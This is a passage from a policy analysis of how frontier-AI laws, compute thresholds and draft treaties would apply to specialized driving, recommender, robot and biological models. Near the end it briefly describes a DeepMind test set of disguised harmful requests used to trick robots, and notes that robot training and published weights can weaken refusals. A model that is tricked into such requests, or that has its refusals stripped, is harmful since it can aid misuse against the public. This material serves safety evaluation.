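Some people who want very strict limits on general AI would treat narrow systems more leniently. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, worries most about systems that combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he proposes strict liability for these systems, so a developer would have to pay for the harm they caused even if it had been careful. A self-driving car lacks generality, so existing regulation and ordinary liability rules would still apply to it.

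The *Appendixes* of *Keep the Future Human* define a narrow system as one with "a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks and operations" that its developer specifically designed and trained it to perform. A strongly general system has a wide range of uses, performs tasks nobody deliberately trained it for, and can readily learn new ones. The appendixes list autonomous vehicles among the systems that aren't strongly general. If tests showed that the example model could also write software and plan chemical experiments, it would be hard to keep calling it narrow, whatever its developer intended.

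The developer would have to claim the exemption by preparing a safety case showing that its model was narrow, which a government agency or an accredited auditor would have to approve. This is a good safeguard against a company calling its general-purpose model a "logistics model", because the company would have to produce evidence before it benefited from the label. Small models would also be exempt, but the limit would be no higher than 10^26 FLOP, so the example model would have to qualify as narrow.

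Even with this exemption from strict liability, the developer of the example model would have to report its training compute, because that duty would begin at 10^25 FLOP. Aguirre also proposes safety tiers that depend on how many of his three properties are strong. A driving model is strongly autonomous, and if it drives as well as a human expert, it also counts as strongly intelligent. The developer of a model with two strong properties would have to register it before training. Before deployment, the developer would need independent audits and a safety case that satisfied the national authorities wherever people could use the model.

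A driving model that was worse than a human expert would have only one strong property, so it would need no registration for training and might need no safety case for deployment. Lighter duties for weaker models make sense when the danger comes from what a model can do, such as help make weapons. They make much less sense for driving, where a less capable model is more dangerous.

The tiers could also duplicate the work of a road agency. Aguirre thinks regulating AI will probably require a new agency. If that agency approved the safety case, the company would need permission from both agencies to put its cars on the road. A country could avoid this by letting its road agency approve safety cases for cars while the new agency kept the register of training runs.

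Aguirre's cap on training compute, which starts at 10^27 FLOP, has no exemption for narrow models. The example model uses a fifth of that, but Keep the Future Human counts compute much more broadly than the European Commission does. A small distilled model would inherit its teacher's training compute, and a model trained on AI-generated data would inherit the compute behind that data, unless a person had significantly changed the data. If the company used synthetic road videos from a model trained with 9 × 10^26 FLOP, the total for its driving model would be 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, making the model illegal even though it only steers and brakes.

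The limits are far lower in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It aims to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks until they can do so safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 FLOP and required approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The proposal's supporters accept that governments aren't yet willing to agree to it.

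Scher and colleagues want explicit exemptions for "safe, application-specific AI activities", such as self-driving cars. Their main text describes narrow AI by its purpose, as work that should serve a particular application, be safe, and not lead to more capable general models. This description is easy to apply to a model trained only on driving, but harder for a robot model that follows spoken instructions, because "household help" could be one application or hundreds.

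The exemption's effect also depends on which restriction it lifts. Scher and colleagues introduce it while discussing limits on research, and they describe the ban on large training runs in general terms. The example model is 200 times over the limit, so if the ban still applied, the company could run its 100,000 chips for only about seven hours instead of 60 days. The exemption would then allow driving research, but the ban would still rule out very large driving models.

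If the exemption did lift the training ban, the coalition would still act long before a road agency. Anyone with a cluster equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors would know where the company's chips were and check what it used them for, while the road agency would have the records from the company's cars. The inspectors and the agency would need to exchange information only if training caused a problem on the road.

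Research would be harder to exempt than finished models, because a better way to train a driving model might also work for a chatbot. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, reduced the computation needed for a given level of ability about sevenfold, equal to around two years of ordinary progress. If a driving laboratory made a similar discovery, publishing the method would help others build powerful general models below the treaty's limit, even if the laboratory's own cars were harmless. Inspectors would therefore have to examine some driving research too.

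### Which regulator would respond

The table illustrates the differences with three incidents. The driving company trains no chatbots. The middle case involves a driving model the company made from another developer's language model, and the other two involve the example model. The row for regulation by spending assumes that a central body enforces the law, and the row for the draft treaty assumes that its exemption permits the training run.

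| Design | Cars pass stopped school buses | The fault comes from another developer's language model | Someone steals the weights during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU division by layer | The vehicle authority acts | The vehicle authority handles the car and the AI Office handles the language model | General cybersecurity law may apply, but the AI Office has no role |
| Stronger sector agencies | The road agency acts, with help from central evaluators | The road agency can demand evidence from both companies | The road agency probably can't act yet |
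| Regulation of developers by spending | The road agency acts | The central body supervises the language model's developer if it spends enough | The central body has no role |
| Aguirre's tiers | The road agency acts, perhaps alongside the body that approved the safety case | Both developers have duties, and two bodies may investigate | A central register lists the model, but its tier has no security duty during training |
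| Draft treaty | The road agency acts | The road agency acts, and the coalition has records of the language model's training | Coalition inspectors already monitor the chips |

The school-bus case is the easiest because the road agency or its European equivalent can act under every design. Under Aguirre's tiers, a second body might have approved the car, which creates some risk of a dispute unless the road agency has the final say over urgent fixes.

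The theft is the hardest case for most of the designs. Europe's AI Office deals with general-purpose models, Engler's subpoenas depend on effects that haven't happened yet, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test leaves out driving research. With Aguirre's register, a government would at least know that the model existed. Adding a duty to secure the weights and report a theft would be a fairly small change, and it wouldn't require a central body to judge how the car drives.

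A road agency with subpoena power might be able to trace a fault to a language model, but that wouldn't allow it to order the developer to retrain a model that thousands of other businesses also use. The AI Office can demand changes to such a model, but it would be reluctant to restrict one just because a single carmaker's version handled school buses badly. Leaving the model alone might well be the right decision for everyone else, but the road agency would then have to keep the affected cars off the road until the carmaker found another solution.

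## Whether training compute is a fair trigger for specialized models

Frontier laws, Aguirre's tiers and the draft treaty all use the number of operations in training as their first test. The example model exceeds their limits, but it is hypothetical. Companies that train real driving, recommender and robot models disclose very little about their compute. There is no public evidence that any of those models was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, although Tesla and Meta both have enough chips to train one that large.

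### What companies have disclosed

Robot models have the best public figures on training compute. Epoch AI's table of models for robotic manipulation, which runs to mid-2025, has none above 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The largest typically used about 1% of the compute of leading models in other fields. RT-2 used 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP, and π0.5, a 2025 model from the start-up Physical Intelligence, used 6.1 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1/3,300 of the example model's compute.

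The highest figure in the table, for PaLM-SayCan, is a little misleading. In this 2022 system, Google's language model PaLM chose what a robot should do next. The figure equals Epoch's figure for PaLM alone, so nearly all of the compute went into language. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) argues that robots have gained little from new frontier models, because small vision-language models already understand commands and identify objects well enough. If so, when a law adds the base model's compute to a robot's total, that total mostly measures something other than how well the robot moves.

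The most detailed evidence on driving comes from Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 research models with at most 118 million parameters each. They later fine-tuned the models with 10^15 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train the smallest, and the largest training budget was more than a hundred times the smallest. The largest runs therefore probably used between 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP, hundreds of thousands of times less than the example model. Waymo's commercial models are surely much larger, but nobody outside the company knows by how much.

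Tesla's hardware is the best clue to how much compute it uses for training. Data Center Dynamics reports that the company finished installing 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips in Texas in late 2024. At 40% of peak speed, those chips could perform 10^25 operations in six days and 10^26 in 58 days. InsideEVs describes plans for more than 100,000 chips at the site, to train humanoid robots as well as cars. Tesla could have trained something like the example model, but it could also have divided the chips among hundreds of smaller experiments.

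GEM, which chooses advertisements on Instagram and Facebook, is the largest recommender with any public figures. Meta (2025) described it as the largest foundation model for recommendation in the industry, "trained at the scale of large language models". According to Meta (2026), GEM now trains on several thousand of the latest chips at 20% to 25% of peak speed, and its training compute quadrupled in a year. Meta doesn't give the total training compute or the length of a run. If GEM uses 5,000 chips, each with a peak of 2 × 10^15 operations a second, it would pass 10^25 FLOP after about seven weeks but would need 17 months to reach 10^26. It may well be above the European threshold but is probably still below the American one.

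Many recommenders are far smaller. The scaling experiments in *LLaTTE* (2026), a study of another large advertising model, used 128 H100 chips, which would take about six years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

| Model | Field | Training compute | Above 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (2025) | Robots | 6.1 × 10^22 | No |
| RT-2 (2023) | Robots | 5.7 × 10^23 | No |
| PaLM-SayCan (2022) | Robots | 2.5 × 10^24, nearly all for language | No |
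| Waymo's research models (2025) | Driving | Roughly 10^20 to 10^21 at most | No |
| Waymo's and Tesla's commercial models | Driving | Undisclosed | Unknown |
| LLaTTE (2026) | Advertising | Undisclosed, on 128 chips | Almost certainly not |
| GEM (2026) | Advertising | Undisclosed, on several thousand chips | Possibly |

Epoch AI also keeps a list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. In mid-2025 it had 33 entries, almost all language models, plus a few video generators. Epoch looked for audio, biology and game-playing models of that size and found none. But it found many of its candidates through public benchmarks and leaderboards, where a company's driving or feed-ranking model would never appear, so the absence of such models from the list is weak evidence that none exceed 10^25 FLOP.

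It can be hard to tell whether even a well-known model exceeds a compute threshold. Epoch lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP in one table and 2.1 × 10^26 in another, and the American threshold lies between these estimates. When Epoch infers compute from benchmark scores, it is typically off by a factor of about two. Outsiders can't estimate compute this way for a model that only its developer can test.

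Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that the five AI developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. It listed recommenders, robotics and biology among the other uses. With that much compute elsewhere, someone may already have trained a specialized model above 10^26 FLOP without disclosing it. This possibility is a reason to make companies report such models, whatever else the law requires of them.

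### What more compute buys in each field

Researchers call the link between compute and performance a scaling law. A common form is

L(C) = a × C^b + L∞

Here C is training compute and L is the loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors. The exponent b is negative, so the loss falls as compute rises, but each added unit of compute lowers it by less. L∞ is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used.

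Most of the evidence for scaling laws comes from language models, but Baniodeh and colleagues found that laws of the same form fit driving models. In simulation, their models also failed less often as training compute rose, with failure defined as crashing or making much more or much less progress than a human driver had. Among driving models of one design, then, training compute is some indication of skill.

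The example model is far beyond the scale of those experiments. The results already curved slightly, which might mean that the models were close to the lowest possible loss, or only that the dataset was too small. If the trend continued, a millionfold increase in compute would require about 440 times as much driving data, or up to 200 million hours. A million cars each recording an hour a day could collect that in under seven months, so a company with a big fleet could conceivably obtain it. Nobody has shown publicly that the extra training would be worth the money.

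The best way to divide training compute between model size and data also varies by field. For the same compute, Waymo's best driving model had about a fiftieth as many parameters as the best language model. With ten times the compute, the best driving model would have about 4.3 times the parameters and use 2.8 times the data. For recommendation models, the *OpenOneRec Technical Report* (2025) found that data should instead grow faster than model size.

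Larger models don't always do better on specialized tasks. *Principled Synthetic Data Enables the First Scaling Laws for LLMs in Recommendation* (2026) trained four language models of increasing size on a mixture of general text and recommendation data. The largest did best on general text, but the advantage of size didn't hold on recommendation tasks, apparently because the scarce recommendation data had to be repeated six or seven times and the larger models memorized it. *Predictable Scaling* (October 2026) described the use of scaling laws to compare versions of a recommender as still largely unexplored.

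None of these scaling laws measures danger, and what a lower loss implies for safety depends on the field. A language model with a lower loss is usually more capable, and so more dangerous if misused. A driving model with a lower loss is probably safer on the road. A recommender with a lower loss predicts more accurately what people will click, which might mean better recipes for a cook or a more compelling stream of self-harm videos for a depressed teenager. *LLaTTE* describes a 0.02% reduction in its error measure as enough to affect revenue, but a regulator can't tell from that figure whether the extra accuracy helped or harmed users.

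Training compute of 10^26 FLOP is a rough sign of what a chatbot can do, but it has no particular meaning for a driving model. A regulator that ranked a chatbot, a driving model and a feed-ranking model by training compute would learn which cost the most to train, but not what each can do.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds mostly accept this, so they want to use compute only as an initial filter. Heim and Koessler would use it to show regulators where large risks might be and to make companies spend enough on understanding those risks. A law could also require some precautions straight away, provided developers could drop them once tests showed they weren't needed.

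*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, takes the same view, noting that even in language models, loss falls smoothly while particular abilities can appear suddenly. Early versions of GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic, and the skill emerged at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute.

A training compute threshold helps identify dangerous models only if models above it are more likely to be dangerous than models below it. That is plausible for language models, but there is no comparable reason to think a driving model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP is more likely to contribute to a catastrophe than one trained with 10^24. The smaller model probably drives worse. A central body could still use the threshold to decide which developers to ask whether their models really are specialized, but this is a much more limited use than finding dangerous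 models.

Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with the number of users, to catch the most widely used models. For specialized models, the number of users could be almost enough on its own. The EU already supervises platforms according to their monthly users. A road agency could pay special attention to any model that steers more than, say, 10,000 cars, since one bad update would affect all of them. But fleet size, unlike training compute, is unknown until the model is on the road.

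### How the objections of 2024 have fared

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argued that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too quickly to support a fixed threshold. Part of the evidence was that small models had begun to outperform much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, for example, easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters.

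The gap in compute was much narrower than that suggests, because Meta trained its small model on a great deal of data. Epoch estimates that Falcon took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and the Llama model 7.2 × 10^23, about a fifth as much. The example supports Hooker's point, but it shows a fivefold error in compute as a measure of ability, not a twentyfold one.

Some of Hooker's complaints are out of date. No model in use met the 10^26 threshold in 2024, but several have since. Hooker also warned that vague rules for counting operations would create loopholes, but the European Commission has since published detailed rules. The complaint that nobody had justified 10^25 or 10^26 over a higher or lower number still stands. Congress copied 10^26 into the FRONTIER Act, and that number has even less basis for driving models than for the language models legislators had in mind.

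Dean Ball made an economic objection in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional that predates his proposal with Ramakrishnan to regulate developers. He argued that companies already try to use less compute because it costs money, and that a threshold gives them another reason to do so. Ball expected that legislators would have to either keep raising the threshold and miss smaller developers who had caught up, or leave it unchanged and regulate much of the industry.

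The leading companies have become more efficient, but they have used the savings for larger training runs. Epoch estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and that Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 24 times as much. Ball was still right that a given ability takes less compute over time. The Institute for Law & AI's article cites research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP when President Biden signed his executive order in October 2023 would take only about 6 × 10^24 three years later, below even the European threshold.

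Ball's point about incentives is more worrying for cars than for chatbots. Suppose a frontier law covered driving models, and a company stopped training at 9 × 10^25 FLOP to avoid it. If Waymo's results hold at that scale, the cars would drive slightly worse than they could have, and the safety law would have caused a few extra crashes.

The biggest change since 2024 is reasoning models, which improve their answers by computing for longer when someone uses them. Most frontier laws rely on the size of the initial training run, and Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that reasoning models could break the link between that size and a model's ability. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, notes that the main threshold rules still don't count compute used after training. In his example, an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one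 pass might need only 10^24 if it can make many attempts. He concludes that thresholds are still useful for a first screening but aren't enough on their own.

Something similar works in driving. Baniodeh and colleagues found that a small model could match a larger one by generating more possible trajectories, up to 1,024. Past a certain point, the larger model took less compute to run for the same accuracy. A car has to choose within a fraction of a second using its onboard chips, so a driving company can't generate extra outputs as freely as a chatbot company can.

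Distillation may matter more for specialized models, since a small student model can learn much of a large teacher's skill. Rivals can also save compute by learning from a leader's mistakes. Epoch AI points out that the final training run comes after a long series of experiments, so a rival who knows what worked could copy the result with a fraction of the compute. A second driving company might match the example model with much less than 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and a compute threshold would treat the two models very differently.

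### What each duty would achieve

Covering too many models does little harm if the extra duties are cheap or useful. The table lists the main duties in the EU's AI Act, which a code of practice sets out in more detail, and the whistleblower protection in California's SB 53. The costs are rough estimates for the example model's developer and assume that a specialist costs $300,000 a year.

| Duty | Value for the example model | Likely cost |
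|---|---|---|
| Notify the regulator | Useful, because otherwise nobody outside the company may know that the model exists | A few thousand dollars |
| Test for dangerous abilities | Almost none, since the model can't take a question about weapons or answer one | A few thousand dollars to explain this, or perhaps $1 million to adapt the tests |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Little, except for a fault that makes the whole fleet fail at once | $750,000 for five people over six months, plus any audit |
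| Report serious incidents | Little for crashes, which the road agency needs to hear about first, but useful for theft | Small, but partly duplicated |
| Protect the weights | Useful | $3 million a year for ten security specialists |
| Protect whistleblowers | Useful, because staff see failures in simulation long before the public sees them on the road | Very little |

The most useful duties are security, notification and whistleblower protection. Security is by far the most expensive, but $3 million is just over 1% of the cost of the training run, and a sensible company would spend much of it anyway to protect a $260 million asset.

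The risk assessment is the most wasteful requirement. A company would spend months explaining that its driving model can't design a virus. The part of the assessment that studies what would happen if every car received the same faulty update could be valuable, but a road agency is better placed to judge it. The agency could also ask for that study from a company whose model was trained with only 10^24 FLOP.

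A feed would benefit slightly more from these duties. Caputo includes mass persuasion and disinformation among the harms that frontier rules address, and a feed can spread both. In Europe, however, the Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to assess such risks, so a second assessment would add little. GEM only chooses advertisements, so much of the assessment would be irrelevant to it.

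The bigger burden falls on the regulator. If a central body had ten people who understood very large models, and two of them spent three months confirming that a driving model can only drive, they would have three months less to examine a chatbot that might help someone attack a power grid. This is the best reason to keep the first check on a specialized model very short.

### Dangerous biological models below the threshold

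The harm from under-inclusion is harder to estimate, because it is unlikely but could be enormous. Biological models are the clearest case. Executive Order 14110 set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as those of DNA or proteins. That is a thousandth of the order's general threshold and about a third of the compute used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

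A specialized biological model can be useful to a weapon-maker even if it can't hold a conversation. Epoch AI's survey of biological models identifies a small group that predict the properties of pathogens, such as how easily a virus spreads or whether it resists drugs. Vaccine laboratories need these predictions, but they would also help someone who wanted to make an outbreak worse. The danger comes from what the model has learned about viruses, and it can learn this without an enormous training run.

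Evo 2, a 2025 model from the Arc Institute, falls between the two thresholds. It has 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code. The 6 × P × D rule therefore gives 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 22 times the biological threshold and a forty-fifth of the general one. Without the lower threshold, the order's interim compute rule would not have covered it.

Compute is a poor guide to danger in this field too. According to AIwire's *Cracking Biology's Code With Evo 2, an AI Trained on 100K Species* (2025), Evo 2's developers left pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data. A second model trained with the same compute but with those pathogens included would be much more worrying, but a compute threshold would treat both alike. Epoch AI finds that the largest protein language models use about ten times as much compute as specialized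 protein models such as AlphaFold, so a threshold tends to catch the broad models first, even if a narrower one is more useful for a particular misuse.

A low threshold also gives up one of the main advantages of a compute trigger, which is that it exempts small laboratories. At the price and efficiency assumed for the example model, 10^23 FLOP costs about $130,000, which many university groups could afford. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* explains that the order left the details of risk evaluation to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency. It would have been reasonable to ask a university group for a short report, but a full set of frontier duties might have ended the project.

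A better rule might require developers to report any model trained on human pathogen data above a modest amount of compute, and exempt a plant-breeding model of the same size. The order had already gone partway by basing its requirements on the type of training data as well as the amount of compute. Legislators would need to act before a model is released, because nobody can recall the copies once a developer publishes the weights, as the Arc Institute did with Evo 2.

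The case for a low compute threshold does not extend to driving models. Every driving model can cause a crash, so a road agency needs to examine all of them, and it can find them by inspecting cars.

### How many models each threshold would cover

By April 2025, about 30 public models had passed 10^25 FLOP and two had passed 10^26, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). Kumar and Manning forecast later totals by projecting how much training compute the world would use and dividing it among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. They expected 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (range 45 to 148).

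Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reaches broadly similar results by a different method. Its central forecast is about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high scenario of 80. By 2030, the central forecast is 235, with a range of 61 to 528.

These forecasts may be too high. Epoch's central scenario assumed that the compute used in the largest training run would keep growing 4.6-fold a year. In mid-2026, a year after Grok 4's release, its training run was still the largest Epoch knew of. Either growth had slowed or companies had stopped disclosing enough for anyone to tell whether it had.

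Neither forecast counts specialized models separately, and both rely on a database of publicly known models, which would miss most feeds and driving systems. If a tenth of the 235 models in Epoch's forecast were specialized, a law without a generality test would cover about two dozen specialized models by 2030. A central body with a small staff could quite easily manage two dozen short checks a year, but full reviews of that many models would be a serious burden.

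Legislators could limit how many models are covered by using a moving threshold. Hooker proposed one that adjusts to the models released each year. Kumar and Manning tested a version that covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, and found that it would cover a median of 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, with little growth.

A threshold tied to the largest training run would suit language models, where the newest abilities usually appear in the largest runs, but it would work oddly for a car. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP and the example driving model would be covered. If another company then trained a chatbot with more than 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the driving model would drop out of the law, even though the same cars would still be on the road with the same faults.

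## Whether specialized models have dangerous abilities outside their field

Training compute is a poor guide to what a driving model can do, but frontier duties might still make sense for one with dangerous abilities unrelated to driving. People debating such abilities often confuse three questions. The first is whether a model trained only on driving could pick up other skills. The second is whether a driving model made from a language model still has the language model's abilities. The third reverses the problem by asking whether general-purpose models can now do the specialized work. There is almost no evidence on models trained from scratch, a fair amount on models made from general-purpose ones, and a lot of very recent work on language models that control robots.

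### Training only on driving logs, clicks or robot movements

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a large model trained only on driving logs, clicks or robot movements is any good at something else.

There is some reason to suspect that specialized models might have dangerous abilities outside their field. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) argues that large models trained on plentiful real-world data can develop abilities beyond their training goal. Image models trained to sort pictures into fixed classes proved useful for new objects and other kinds of tasks. Language models trained only to predict the next token learned to do modular arithmetic and solve word problems.

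However, unlike internet text, road video doesn't contain a mixture of many tasks. Millions of hours of it would show pedestrians, weather and moving vehicles, but almost no chemistry or computer code. A driving model might be good at predicting how a falling ladder will move, but it would be very surprising if it could break into a computer network.

The closest experiment used other kinds of data. In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) trained models first on material such as music, artificial grammars and cellular automata (grids of cells that change according to simple rules), and then on language. These models became better at predicting text than models that started from random parameters, though they still had to learn language from text. They didn't consistently do better on tests of language ability, and extra language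 data was a more efficient way to improve them.

A similar experiment on a driving model would give it a new output layer, train it briefly on text about network security, and compare it with a model of the same size that had received only that brief training. If the driving model learned much faster, it must have had something relevant to build on. Even then, a criminal would do better to start with a downloadable language model, which already contains far more information about networks, so the result should worry a regulator only if the driving model outperformed the language model.

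This is too little evidence to justify making the example model's developer run a full set of frontier tests for weapons and hacking. Regulators would learn more from one good government-funded experiment than from requiring every driving company to look for skills that nobody has observed. Some abilities appear only in larger models, so a company would have to lend the researchers a large one.

### What robot training does to a general-purpose model

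Robot models like RT-2 are called vision-language-action models. Most start as vision-language models, which developers train further on recordings of people operating robots by remote control. This further training can destroy abilities the model had before, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

*Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured the loss by giving twelve tests of image and text understanding to general-purpose models and to the robot models made from them. OpenVLA, a robot model made from Prismatic, scored zero on ten of the twelve. Hancock and colleagues made their own robot model, VLM2VLA, from Google's Gemma 3, and it kept more than 85% of Gemma 3's performance. The table gives four of the tests.

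| Test | Prismatic, then OpenVLA | Gemma 3, then VLM2VLA |
|---|---|---|
| College-level questions with images | 35.0, then 26.3 | 46.0, then 42.7 |
| Questions about documents | 17.5, then 0 | 80.6, then 78.4 |
| Questions about charts | 16.7, then 0 | 55.1, then 58.3 |
| Reading text in images | 32.0, then 0 | 75.0, then 63.9 |

OpenVLA's 26.3 on the college questions isn't much of an exception, because most of them are multiple-choice and guessing would score nearly as well.

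VLM2VLA differs in two ways. Hancock and colleagues wrote the robot's movements as ordinary text, such as an instruction to move forward by 4.2 centimetres, so the new data was more like Gemma's earlier training data. They also used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. A version that used arbitrary symbols for the movements kept about as much general ability, so low-rank adaptation was probably the main reason the model kept that ability.

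The retained knowledge helped the robot. It could follow an instruction in Hindi, although its robot training was in English. When told to pick up the item above Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character absent from the robot data, it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 30% for the version with arbitrary symbols.

*TwinBrainVLA* (Yu, Lian and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger loss. After a small version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL was trained on robot data alone, its score on a test called POPE fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. POPE asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, so guessing would get about half of them right. A score near zero suggests that the model had stopped giving recognizable answers, though it may still have had the knowledge.

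Other work supports this more cautious reading. *LangForce* (2026) cites an explanation called spurious forgetting, in which robot training overwrites the links between images and words. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) restores lost abilities by merging parameters, with no extra training. A regulator therefore shouldn't treat a zero on a language test as proof that a robot model is harmless. Merging itself adds little danger, though, because anyone who can do it already has the original general-purpose model and its abilities.

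Researchers disagree about whether mixing general data into the robot training prevents the loss. Yu and colleagues mixed the two kinds of data equally and still saw a steep decline. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 also had mixed training, and it scored only 4.6 on documents in Hancock and colleagues' tests. But *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) reports that a robot model with mixed training scored only slightly below its base model on most general tests. Those tests came after the model's main training stage, and later training on particular robots might have lowered its scores further. The proportions of the mixture also matter, and Hancock and colleagues point out that they are expensive to tune. Hancock's and Yu's teams were both promoting alternatives to mixing, so they had some interest in showing that it fails.

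Developers have a commercial reason to prevent this forgetting, because robots work less well when they forget what words mean. *LangForce* describes a training method that preserves the ability to converse and also raised average success on four simulated tasks from 55.2% to 66.5%. Yu and colleagues put two copies of the general-purpose model in the robot, trained one to control movement, and left the other unchanged. With one small base model, this raised success from 52.5% to 58.4%. A robot with this design contains a complete general-purpose model, even if it is labeled as specialized. As these methods spread, robot models will probably forget less, so regulators shouldn't count on forgetting to make them safe.

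### Driving models and recommenders made from language models

The evidence on driving is thinner. In *Towards Zero-Shot Transfer Across Embodiments For Driving VLAs* (2026), a small Qwen model correctly answered 29.2% of a set of questions about traffic scenes. Its score fell to 11.1% after training on one driving dataset and to 7.0% after training on two. When the questions made up about a tenth of the training examples, the score rose to 60.2%.

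That last figure mostly reflects training on the same kind of question. The test covers only traffic, so a model could do well on it even if it had forgotten everything about biology. Still, training on the question data slightly reduced the model's error in predicting where the car would end up, so driving companies have the same incentive as robot companies to keep some language ability in their models.

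Waymo's research model EMMA is a more realistic case because it started from Gemini, a much more capable base. *EMMA* (2024) describes how Waymo recast driving as questions about what the cameras saw, with all answers, even planned paths, written as plain text. This resembles Hancock and colleagues' approach, which suggests that much of Gemini's ability would survive. But the headline results cover only driving tasks, such as planning a path and detecting objects, so they don't show how well EMMA could still write software or explain a chemical reaction.

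The *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) compares OneReason, a recommender made from the eight-billion-parameter language model Qwen3-8B, with recommenders made by an older method, LC-Rec. When OneReason reasons step by step before answering, it keeps the original model's abilities on four general tests, including graduate-level science questions and school mathematics. The LC-Rec recommenders lost a great deal on all four. Two recommenders could therefore show a viewer identical feeds even if only one could still solve a physics problem.

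### Whether testing the base model once is enough

If the base model is large enough, frontier law already requires its developer to test it. That test is probably enough for knowledge of subjects like chemistry, because training on road video or recordings of robot arms won't add any information about nerve agents. The specialized model should therefore have at most its base model's knowledge of these subjects.

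Training a chatbot to control a robot could weaken its safeguards while leaving its knowledge of chemistry intact. A chatbot refuses to help with a weapon because its developer trained it to, and robot training changes the same parameters that store this behavior. None of the retention studies tested whether models still refuse after robot training. The studies also offer only indirect evidence about dangerous knowledge in the largest models, because their questions cover things like charts, documents and traffic, and most of their models are small, with 2 to 12 billion parameters.

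A test of the base model would also miss what it can do when it controls a robot. The robot company Galbot's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) tested models controlling simulated robot hands on ten tasks, such as hanging up a mug. The language model GPT-6 Astra averaged 16.6 points out of 100 alone, and a version of the robot-control model π0.5 trained for these tasks averaged 44.2. When Astra checked and occasionally corrected π0.5, they averaged 61.6, although Astra's corrections made up only 12% of the steps. Testing either model separately would have underestimated what they could do together.

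Whether a specialized model's dangerous abilities outside its field matter to the public depends on what users can ask the finished product to do. A robotaxi passenger chooses a destination and a viewer taps on videos, but neither can ask the underlying model about viruses, even if the model could answer.

Humanoid robots give users much more access. As SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) explains, many of them use one model to plan a task and another to turn the plan into movements. The movement model may have lost most of its general knowledge, but the planner needs its own. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) presents that family's planner as still a strong general-purpose model, on measures that include graduate-level science and computer programming. A person who can speak freely to such a robot can use these abilities unless the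 robot refuses.

A specialized model may not refuse harmful requests reliably. Google DeepMind has published a set of several hundred harmful requests disguised as ordinary ones, to test whether people can trick robots. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, reports that the robot planner Gemini Robotics ER 2 resisted 82% of them, while the newer general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5%.

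Publishing a model's weights lets people use it without the product's limits. Nvidia's Alpamayo driving models are open, and *Google and Boston Dynamics teams team up* says the first has 10 billion parameters. A passenger in a car that uses Alpamayo cannot access the model, but a programmer can download it and retrain it or give it a different output.

| Product | What a user can ask for | Further test of the finished model |
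|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi with no chat feature | A destination | None, if the developer shows that only driving commands come out |
| Feed made from a language model | More or fewer videos of some kind | None for weapons or hacking, while the model stays on the company's servers |
| Humanoid that takes spoken instructions | Almost anything | Refusals, both in words and in movements |
| Any specialized model with published weights | Whatever the weights can do after retraining | Retained abilities, before publication |

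These extra tests would apply to far fewer companies than a rule covering every large specialized model. Whether a model needs them also has little to do with how much compute was used to train it. A humanoid robot whose planner took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train could be a much better target for misuse than the example model, which took four times as much.

### General-purpose models that do specialized work

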